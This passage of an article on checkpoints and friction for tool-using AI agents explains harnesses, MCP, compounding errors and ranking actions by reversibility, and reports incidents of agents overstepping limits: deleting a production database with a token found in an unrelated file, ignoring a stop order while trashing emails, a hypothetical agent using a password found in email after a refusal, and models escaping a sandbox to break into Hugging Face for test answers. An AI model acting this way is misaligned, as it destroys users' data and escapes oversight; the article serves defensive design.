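# Checkpoints and friction for AI agents that chain actions across systems

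## How an agent acts across several systems in one run

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model requests actions in other software and uses the results to choose the next action. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, databases and payment services, and a single run may use all of them without a person watching. A mistake early in the run can affect a customer or a bank account before anyone notices it. Developers try to prevent this with checkpoints and friction. A checkpoint is a point that the agent cannot pass until a person, a program or a rule allows it. (Engineers also use the word for a saved state that a system can be restored to, but "snapshot" is a clearer name for that.) Friction is a broader term for anything added on purpose before or during an action to slow or restrict it, such as a confirmation, a delay, a limit or a narrower permission.

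When a chatbot has no tools, a person carries out each step, which works somewhat like a checkpoint. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a model that suggests a list of steps and a user who opens the calendar, creates the ticket, sends the email and updates the customer record by hand. Granados regards this manual work as lost time, and much of it is, but it also gives the user a chance to notice that a step is wrong. The user loses that chance when an agent carries out the steps.

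### The path of one tool call

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent has to find the order, check it against the returns policy, correct the records, refund the money and reply. Each time it needs outside software, it makes a tool call, which is a single request such as a database query, a shell command or a payment.

The model cannot carry out any of these actions itself. It emits a structured request and other code runs the operation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for Claude models. That code belongs to the harness, the software around the model that passes its tool calls on for execution and can hold or refuse them. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment (the files, databases and services in which the agent acts)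 and from the platform through which a company delivers the agent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, defines the harness more narrowly in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop.

For the refund itself, the path runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each entry on the list has a name, a description and a schema, which fixes the fields that a request must contain.
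2. The model outputs a request with the name of the refund tool and two arguments, an order number and an amount.
3. The harness reads the request. At this moment nothing has happened outside, and the harness can still refuse the call or hold it for a check.
4. If the harness lets the call through, the request goes to the payment service with a credential, usually an access token that proves permission.
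5. The payment service verifies the token, pays the refund and returns a result.
6. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or hits some other stop, such as a length limit.

The third step is the natural place for a checkpoint. After that point, only the payment service's own rules can stop the refund, and those rules cover whether the token permits refunds of that size but not whether this customer should get one.

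Some calls skip the third step on the shop's own computers. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and one request from an application may set off several searches or code runs before a response comes back. The application usually receives a record of these calls after they have run. A shop that wants to check every call therefore has to know where each tool runs.

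The sixth step turns single calls into a chain, a sequence in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop, in which a tool's output returns to the agent as new information and the agent refines its plan. Chaining makes agents useful, but it also lets a mistake in one call affect later ones. Suppose the customer search returns two people with similar names and the model picks the wrong one. The order lookup, the change to the record, the refund and the email will all be correctly formed calls that carry the wrong person's details.

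Error messages give little protection against this. A tool can report that a date is in the past or a value is out of range, and the model can correct the request and try again. A refund on the wrong order triggers no error message, because the order exists and the amount is valid. The service reports success, and the model continues.

### How one agent reaches many services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The maintainers' introduction to the Model Context Protocol compares it to a USB-C port, which lets one kind of plug work with many devices. A service connects through an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools and accepts calls to them. The application that contains the model, called the host, runs one client for each server. The refund agent might have one server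 for the mailbox, one for customer and order records and one for payments, and connecting it to the warehouse would take one more. According to the July 2026 release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download the standard's main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Many of those downloads are presumably automatic, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of working agents, but it suggests that this kind of connection has become common.

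Under the Model Context Protocol's architecture, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This is sensible for privacy, but it limits what a server can check. The payment server receives an order number and an amount, but not the customer's message or the search result with two similar names in it. A check that compares the refund with what the customer wrote has to run in the host, or the host has to send it the history.

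Since the July 2026 version, MCP has also had no sessions, so each request is independent. A server that needs continuity between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping basket's identifier, and the model copies it into later calls. The only link between two calls in a run may be that string in the model's context.

The standard requires some protections but only recommends human control. In the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers "must" validate inputs, apply access controls and limit the rate of calls. But there "should" always be a human able to deny a call, and applications "should" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. The protocol prescribes no particular way for users to interact with tools. A developer can therefore follow every binding rule and still ship an agent that never asks for confirmation. The July 2026 version makes asking easier because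 a server can now respond to a call by requesting more input, then wait for the reply before it acts. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the release post that this would let its tools confirm with the user before running a query that deletes data.

### What "unrestricted" means in practice

An unrestricted agent is one with broad credentials, no confirmation before any call and no limit on volume. Most of this comes from convenience. A developer requests every permission at the start to avoid permission errors, and a user tired of confirmation prompts switches them off.

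Credentials are the main limit on how far a mistake can spread. An access token's scopes define what its holder may do, and a wildcard scope such as `db:*` permits every operation on a database. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against such tokens because they enlarge the blast radius, which is everything that one wrong action or misused credential could affect. The warning is about stolen tokens, but an agent has the same broad permissions when it makes a mistake. If the refund agent's token covers the whole shop database, a confused run can reach supplier contracts and staff accounts, whereas a token limited to order records and refunds would confine the damage to those.

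The maintainers recommend starting with a small set of low-risk scopes and adding more when an operation first needs them. They also call it a common mistake to bundle unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts. But under their fallback rule, when a server does not name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server supports and leaves the consent step to determine which are granted. They justify this by saying that a general-purpose client rarely has enough information about a service to choose well. That is fair, but it means that a carelessly configured server leads to broad credentials by default, and the safeguard is a single click by a user who may be tired of prompts.

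Without a limit on volume, an agent can repeat a small mistake until the total loss is large. One mistaken refund is a small loss to a shop, but if the model misreads a policy and applies it to every open order, a payment service with no cap will accept all of the refunds. Liu makes a related point about credentials, listing insufficiently scoped access to shells, files and message channels among the risks of the harness.

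Whether the shop can recover from a mistake is separate from how far the damage spreads. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects at acceptable cost. A mistaken refund fits this definition because, although some customers would pay it back if the shop wrote to them, chasing the rest would soon cost more than it recovered. An email is more plainly irreversible, since the recipient may already have read it. A changed delivery address in the order record is easy to put back, provided the shop kept the old value and notices the mistake in time.

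### The refund agent in figures

The refund agent makes 20 tool calls per run and does 100 runs a day. Each call has a 0.5% chance of doing something it should not, such as reading the wrong record or refunding the wrong amount. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Kind of call | Per run | Per day | Expected errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads of messages, records and policies | 12 | 1,200 | 6 |
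| Reversible writes to customer and order records | 5 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Emails to customers | 2 | 200 | 1 |
| Refunds | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All calls | 20 | 2,000 | 10 |

One human check takes 30 seconds of attention and costs $0.50, which amounts to $60 an hour.

The table's least realistic assumption is that every call is equally likely to fail. A real agent would probably fail more often on an ambiguous customer search than on a routine status update, and its failures would cluster in unusual cases. The table also leaves out errors carried over from earlier calls. If a wrong read leads the model to refund the wrong order, the half a refund per day in the last column doesn't include that refund. Reads change nothing themselves, but they make up 12 of the 20 calls and supply the facts on which the other eight depend.

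### From approval points to levels of autonomy

The idea that a person should approve a machine's most serious actions is older than language models. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) was an early attempt to apply it to agents built on those models. The paper proposed a set of safety practices and divided responsibility for them among the model's developer, the deployer who builds a system around the model, and the user. GPT-4 could then complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, so the paper mostly addressed problems that had yet to arise. In its main example, a user who does not live in Japan tells a shopping assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. To help prevent this, the developer could have built a more reliable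 model, the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent.

Shavit and colleagues recommended requiring approval for decisions too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large irreversible financial transaction. For other decisions they suggested lighter measures. An agent could time out periodically until a person reviewed and reauthorised it, and a ledger of completed actions could replace prior approval where those actions were easier to reverse. They warned that approval can become a "rubber stamp" when users lack the context to understand a request or face so many that they only glance at each one. An agent barred from an action might also send a permitted email that persuades someone else to take it. The paper left most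 of these issues as open questions, including which interactions should always need approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a later essay with example systems from June 2025, ranks the choices by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who can take over any part of the task. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and direction but no longer does the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it is stuck, needs a credential or wants sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

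The essay's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which grows with the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy but almost no power to do harm. The refund agent has more tools, and the shop can set its autonomy without changing the model. The shop's staff are observers if the harness runs all 20 calls without asking, and approvers if it holds the refund until they sign off.

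Other schemes use level numbers differently. Su and colleagues also have five levels, but theirs track what the agent can do, from a stateless tool at level 1 to a fully autonomous system at level 5. Their "consultant" and "collaborator", at levels 2 and 3, are kinds of agent rather than user roles. The user's role is more practical for deciding where to put a checkpoint, because a developer can change it in the harness. It still leaves the hardest part of level 4 unsettled, because the approver signs off on consequential actions and, according to the essay, an agent may struggle to tell reliably which actions those are.

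## Why damage grows when a chain runs unchecked

A tool call that looks harmless can lead to serious harm through the calls that follow it. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's record, the harm comes several calls later, when the agent pays out money and sends an email. This is one reason consequential actions are hard to pick out in advance.

The damage from an unchecked chain grows for five reasons. A longer chain has more chances for error, and later calls may build on a false belief. The agent may also gain access to more systems as it works. Individually harmless calls can combine to cause harm, and the whole run can finish before anyone looks at it. These problems get worse when a chain crosses between systems, because each system receives a single valid request and usually nobody has a log or an undo function that covers them all.

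### More calls give more chances of error

Let p be the chance that one call goes wrong and n the number of calls in a run. If errors are independent of one another, the chance that a run contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one call goes right, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n calls do. For the refund agent, p is 0.005 and n is 20. The chance of a clean run is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of runs contain at least one error. The shop expects 10 errors a day but only 9.5 bad runs, because about every other day one run has two or more errors.

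| Calls in a run | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 200 | 63.3% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can get before the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level s. That length is ln(s) / ln(a), where a is the accuracy of each step. At the refund agent's 99.5% accuracy, the chance of a flawless run falls to half after about 138 calls. If the shop halved the error rate, that length would double to about 277. Sinha and colleagues see this as good news, because a small gain in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. But a company that responds to a better model by giving it longer chains may end up with as many bad runs as before.

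Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself.

Neither assumption is likely to hold for the refund agent, whose errors would probably cluster in unusual cases. Suppose 10 of the day's 100 runs are unusual and have a 4% error rate per call, while the other 90 have a rate of about 0.11%. The average is still 0.5%, but only about 7.6 runs a day contain an error, and 5.6 of those are among the 10 unusual ones. With clustering, fewer runs go wrong, but those that do contain more errors each on average. This helps a shop that can recognise an unusual case early.

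Self-correction would also lower the share of bad runs, to about 4.9% if the agent repaired half of its errors before they had any effect. That is plausible for a mistyped search but less so for a refund, since the money has left by the time the agent notices. Asking a model to check itself is also less reliable than it sounds. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier answers at every turn, some improved at first and then ran out of context, while others made new arithmetic errors in the recheck.

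The 0.5% error rate may be far too high or too low for a given model. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.01% per step under the formula. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. But the steps in the test were lookups and additions in a clean list, which are much easier to process than a customer's ambiguous complaint.

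Crossing systems adds steps to a chain. A refund agent, for example, has to match a message to a customer, the customer to an order, and the order to a payment. Each match takes at least one call that the agent might not need if all the records were in a single shared database.

### Later calls build on a false belief

An early mistake changes the information behind every later choice, so damage can increase even if the later steps contain no new mistakes. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how an agent feeds a flawed result back into its own decisions, so that a minor hallucination or a noisy tool output can grow into a planning error.

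The main experiment by Sinha and colleagues illustrates this. They gave models a list of many five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added correctly, even when the previous total was wrong. A model could therefore perform every step after its first mistake correctly and still finish with the wrong sum. Similarly, after the refund agent picks the wrong customer, it can perform every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result.

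The experiment also showed that accuracy fell during a run. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of the runs would still have been free of mistakes.

To find out why models become less accurate over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and varied the share of wrong ones. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model with its own mistakes in its context becomes more likely to make others. Very large models handled a long, correct history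 almost perfectly but still did worse when the history contained errors.

Self-conditioning had little effect on models that reason before they answer. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since many newer agents use such models, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem now than it was in 2025. But reasoning doesn't remove the original false belief, so an agent working from the wrong customer's order will still refund the wrong customer, however carefully it reasons.

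It is harder to say how often this happens in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They acknowledge that judging whether steps in these tasks are correct is subjective, so the figures are better evidence that the pattern occurs outside the laboratory exercise than of how often it occurs.

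False beliefs also spread between agents. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, developed a Top 10 for agents with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Its eighth entry, ASI08, covers cascading failures. In *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, Fainstein quotes a definition in which a single fault, such as a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory, "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". Fainstein also describes feedback loops, in which two agents' outputs become each other's inputs. Although the definition refers to several agents, a single agent's chain can fail in much the same way when the conversation history carries a fault from one call to the next.

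Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured the spread of one planted false claim through groups of agents. Their model has two main quantities. The first, β, is the chance that a message containing the claim leads the agent that receives it to rely on it. The other, δ, is the rate at which agents drop the claim again, whether through self-correction, outside verification or forgetting. An error grows at first if

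β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, is a measure of how strongly messages circulate among the agents. Put simply, an error spreads when agents pick it up faster than they drop it.

In the fitted results, agents hardly ever dropped a false claim once they had picked it up. When agents worked in layers and passed output from one layer to the next, the rate of spread (β) was 0.92, the rate of dropping the claim (δ) was only 0.005, and 92% of the agents relied on the claim at the end. With one central agent, δ was zero and the claim reached every agent. In a decentralised group, β was much lower at 0.37, so the claim spread more slowly, but it still reached 98% of agents. Researchers planted these claims and tracked whether agents repeated or relied on them, so the results don't measure how often errors arise naturally. They suggest that a group of agents is a poor substitute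 for an outside check once a false claim is circulating.

Errors don't always spread, though. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that agents can amplify, weaken or correct an error, and that a score for the final answer doesn't show which of these happened. They measured each agent's response to errors separately and used the results to predict how errors would travel through the whole system. Across six workflows and three base models, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. The tests used knowledge and reasoning tasks, not payments or deletions, but the result supports checking how each agent handles bad input, since a group's overall success rate doesn't show where to intervene.

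### Access accumulates during a run

A developer can list the credentials an agent has at the start of a run, but the agent may have more by the end. Mailboxes, configuration files and tool results often contain passwords and tokens for other systems. Suppose the refund agent needs to know whether a returned kettle has arrived, but the warehouse system rejects its request. In an old email thread, the agent finds a password that one employee sent another. If it uses the password, a run that the shop planned for three systems reaches a fourth.

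The agent should have stopped when it was refused, but it has treated the refusal as one more obstacle to get around. The warehouse system can't distinguish this from ordinary use, because it checks the password but not how the agent got it.

Access can also come from other agents or from the developer. In its summary of another OWASP entry, on identity and privilege abuse, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* lists cached credentials, inherited roles and permissions passed on by accident. An agent that starts a helper agent may pass on all its permissions when the helper needs only one. Each new credential increases the damage that later mistakes can do, even mistakes unrelated to why the credential was obtained.

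### Calls that are harmless alone can do harm together

The refund agent is allowed to read customers' addresses and send emails, and both permissions are reasonable. But if it copies one customer's address into an email to another, it discloses personal data through two permitted calls. Repeating a permitted call can also cause harm, since a limit on the size of each refund won't prevent the agent from refunding the same order several times.

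TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) gives a similar warning from Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI agents that respond to computer outages. He says an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by taking further actions based on it. For example, an agent that has misdiagnosed a fault may keep restarting a service or making other routine repairs, each sensible by itself, while the service gets worse.

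A check that examines one call at a time will often miss such combinations. Adversa AI, a security vendor that sells protection against cascading failures, argues that these failures can bypass stepwise human checks because agents plan and delegate on their own. The reasoning is sound despite the commercial interest. The mail server receives an email to a valid address, and the database records an ordinary read. Only someone who saw both facts could tell that the email contains another person's address.

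### Machine speed outruns detection

The loss from a repeated mistake is roughly how often the agent repeats it multiplied by the time until someone stops it. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy and approves every claim, it issues up to 100 wrong refunds a day. A bookkeeper who checks refunds against returned goods every evening could find the problem after 100 payments, but one who checks weekly might find it after 700.

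Other agents act much faster. In the PocketOS case below, a deletion took nine seconds, while a single human check at the shop takes 30. A person watching the screen would hardly have had time to react.

Speed is mainly a problem for checks that happen after an action. If the harness holds a call until someone approves it, the agent's speed doesn't matter for that call because the agent has to wait. With monitoring and alerts, the agent may take further actions before anyone responds.

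Mistakes take longer to detect when the chain crosses systems, because the signs may appear far from the cause. A customer who never receives her refund will probably write to the shop, and the agent handles that mailbox. In another run, the agent reads her complaint, finds the refund recorded as complete, and may tell her the money is on its way.

### One wrong customer match

Suppose Anna Lind writes to the shop about a broken kettle. The agent searches for her name and picks the wrong customer from the results, Anne Lind, who bought the same kettle that month.

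| Call | Why the system accepts it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the customer records | The query is valid | The model takes Anne's record for Anna's |
| Read the order and the returns policy | The order exists and is recent enough | Anne's order qualifies for a refund |
| Update the customer and order records | The agent may write to both | Anne's history now contains a return she never made |
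| Refund the order | The order is paid and the amount matches | Anne receives Anna's money |
| Reply to the complaint | The address is valid | Anna reads that the shop has refunded her |
| Send a receipt to the address on file | The address is valid | Anne receives details of Anna's complaint |

This wrong read counts as one of the shop's 10 expected errors a day, but it spoils all eight calls in the run that change something: five writes, one refund and two emails. Each system's own log looks normal. The record system logged permitted writes, the payment service logged a valid refund, and the mail server logged two delivered messages. To discover the mistake, someone would have to compare who sent the complaint with who received the money, which are recorded in different systems.

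Repair is just as fragmented. Staff can fully undo only the changes to the records. Restoring the records alone would also erase the record of a refund that had taken place.

A stop just before the first write would have left nothing to repair. If the shop could add only one stop, the refund would be a sensible place for it, because comparing the complainant's email address with the one on the order would have revealed the mismatch before any money moved. Anne's record would still need correcting, but the emails, which follow the refund, would not have gone out.

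### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The main account is by its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data. As Crane describes it, the chain went like this:

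1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It settled on deleting a Railway storage volume as the solution, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a credential for sending commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
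4. It sent Railway a single request with the token, a delete command and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway accepted the request without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

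Most of the mechanisms described above appear in these six steps. A small error message started the chain, and the agent picked up a credential that the task had never required. It also seems to have believed, wrongly, that the deletion would affect only staging. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed this. He treats the reply as a confession, but a model's explanation after the event is new text and may not describe what led to the call, so the order of the calls is better evidence.

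Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so the API treated the request like one from a deployment script. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API ran it immediately. Each part followed its own rules, and none required anyone to check the production deletion against the staging task.

Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token's permissions and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it allowed everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace or a project, but that PocketOS had one with access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The disagreement hardly matters for the agent's blast radius, since the token in the file could delete the database either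 way.

Accounts differ on how the chain began. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was running the agent against live infrastructure, while Crane says the task was in staging. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent received its access through an API key and misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post does not mention such a command and says the agent found the token by itself. He was closer to the events than either outlet, but he also had reason to blame his suppliers.

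Reports of the recovery also conflict. In his first post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup and was reconstructing later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial restore with significant gaps, and Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. But according to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered the database and the customer had "all their data" back. He explains that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable. Business Today mentions a later update in which Crane said the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports the recovery too. The most likely explanation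 is that the reports of missing data describe an earlier stage.

Even a full recovery didn't undo all the damage from that weekend. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The payment service Stripe was still billing some newer PocketOS clients who were missing from the restored database. The database no longer matched Stripe's records, and Crane expected reconciling the two to take weeks.

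The credential mismatch was the earliest good place to stop, because the agent could have reported the problem and waited. The last was the deletion request, where requiring a confirmation that the agent couldn't supply itself would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent believed about the volume. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

### An inbox and 48,000 files

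In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and which users can connect to many services. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

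Her real inbox was much larger. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the inbox filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The software then compacted the history, replacing earlier material with a shorter version, and Yue's instruction was lost. The agent carried on with the clean-up even after she used her phone to order it to stop. She finally ran to her computer and shut down the processes by hand.

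According to the agent's message, which Yue published, it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, so some were probably recoverable. Headlines described the inbox as wiped, but the loss was small compared with the one at PocketOS. Yue's checkpoint existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and it disappeared when the task became large enough to need it. Shortening a model's history can be useful, since Sinha and colleagues found that it reduced self-conditioning, but a business that does this should keep its approval rules outside that history.

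Screenshots in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* show that the agent announced a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. If the harness had paused the first bulk deletion after that message, Yue could have refused it before losing any email.

The second case, from September 2026, has weaker support. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has since disappeared, and the press accounts rely on what the developer wrote.

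TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer asked the agent to repair software that analyses stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required a fresh copy of a test environment. The old one contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the old environment, the deletion followed the junctions and removed the originals.

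The clean-up removed about 55,550 files, or roughly 540 per second. At that rate, it would have removed about 16,000 in the 30 seconds that one human check takes at the shop. It also destroyed the stored contents in the project's local Git repository, which tracks versions of the code. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files' contents.

The agent's undo function would not have been enough either. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, citing Claude Code's documentation, notes that the function can reverse changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not deletions, moves or copies made through shell commands. A single run can use both methods, in which case the function can undo only part of it.

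There should have been a checkpoint just before the deletion, listing the files that the command would actually remove. Only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. A total more than seven times as high should have alerted the developer, even without any knowledge of junctions, and a simple program could have flagged it too.

### The Hugging Face breach

TechTarget reports that in July 2026, two OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. They should have been stopped at the first connection from the test environment to the internet, since they could not have reached Hugging Face without it. When a chain involves more than one model, the stop has to cover all of them, because halting one lets the others continue.

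## Ranking actions by the harm they could do

In each of these cases, stopping at one particular call would have prevented most of the damage, but the right call is much easier to pick out afterwards. Checking all 2,000 of the refund agent's daily calls would cost the shop $1,000 and take almost 17 hours of attention, most of it spent on harmless reads. The shop needs to rank calls beforehand by the harm they could do, so that it can decide which ones to check.

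### What makes an action harmful

Reversibility is the usual starting point. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, and whoever ran the action must be able to write it back without another person's help. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. Of the refund agent's changes, only its edits to the shop's own records can meet all three conditions.

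The scale has five classes. R0 actions have no outside effects, and R1 actions can be undone exactly. For R2 actions, a compensating action (a later action that offsets the first without erasing it) leads to an acceptable result at a known cost. Recovering from an R3 action requires a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, and R4 actions are irreversible. A wrong refund probably belongs in R3.

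Restoring an old state can also do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file from a snapshot after someone else had edited it, they erased the later edit in all eight tests. If the shop restored last night's order records to fix one mistake, it would also lose today's legitimate changes.

Reversibility doesn't measure the size of the harm. An email thanking a customer is irreversible and almost always harmless, while a wrong price on the shop's website is easy to correct but could cost thousands of dollars in an afternoon. The harm also depends on how many people or records are affected and how sensitive the data is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for describing agents at banks, includes both, along with an agent's level of autonomy and its effect on customers and markets. It treats an autonomous agent that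 can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but adds that access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

Harm to outsiders deserves extra weight because the shop can't repair it alone. The shop can correct its own records after confusing Anna Lind with Anne Lind, but it can't make Anne forget the details of Anna's complaint.

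The last factor is how clearly the user authorised this action on this target. Overreach is any action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, whatever the agent's reason. The PocketOS deletion was overreach even though the token permitted it, because a credential only determines what an agent can do. A user may also authorise an action but not its real target, as when the clean-up of an old test environment deleted a developer's live files.

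Security teams often start instead with whether an attacker can influence the agent. Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, *Zero risk isn't the job*, begins with what untrusted content the agent takes in, such as outside email or web pages. According to the guide, an agent that takes in none has "near zero" agent-specific risk. That understates the risk, because no attacker was involved at PocketOS. The guide's other questions, about what actions the agent can take, on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread, also apply to the agent's own mistakes.

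### Why the tool's name is not enough

A delete command can clear a scratch folder or a production database, depending on its arguments. At PocketOS, those arguments included the identifier of a storage volume. The same request would have been routine with the identifier of a disposable test volume. A ranking that gives every tool one fixed position will therefore either interrupt people when an agent deletes a scratch folder or let the agent delete a production database unchecked.

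Waghmare and Sufi built a program that reads a tool call's arguments before it assigns a class. It starts with the class for the worst effect the tool can have and lowers it only if the arguments match a narrow form its rules list as safer. A call it doesn't recognise gets R4. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering the class just because a call contains no obviously dangerous word, since a database query that begins with SELECT, the standard command for reading, can still run a function that changes data.

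Sometimes even a call's arguments don't show how much harm it could do. In one experiment, closing and restoring a browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich editor was lost in all three. The junctions in the file deletion are a more serious example. Before ranking a destructive call, the harness should work out what its arguments point to.

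The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach hints to its tools, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive. These hints are convenient but coarse. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 481 tools themselves, and their labels differed from the classes derived from the hints for 118 of them. In 61 cases, the difference would have changed whether a person had to approve the call. But their labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, he agreed with only 75. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the hints leave out information than that the labels are right.

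An action's risk also depends on what happened earlier in the run. For example, sending an email is more dangerous once the agent has read private records. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once the agent has read data, requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of them. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule that required approval for writes but not reads would have stopped it in 18. The guard added only nine approvals across 1,209 ordinary runs.

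All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page fetch as a possible leak. This precaution is reasonable because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, but it means the result depends on one modelling choice. It also shows that "read" is too broad a category, since it covers both reading an order from the shop's own database, which sends nothing outside, and opening a link from a customer's email, which might.

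### When a check is worth its cost

A shop can turn these factors into a rough rule by comparing the expected loss with and without a check. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and a the cost of asking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the shop pays a and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Asking is cheaper when

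a + p × (1 − c) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × c × L > a

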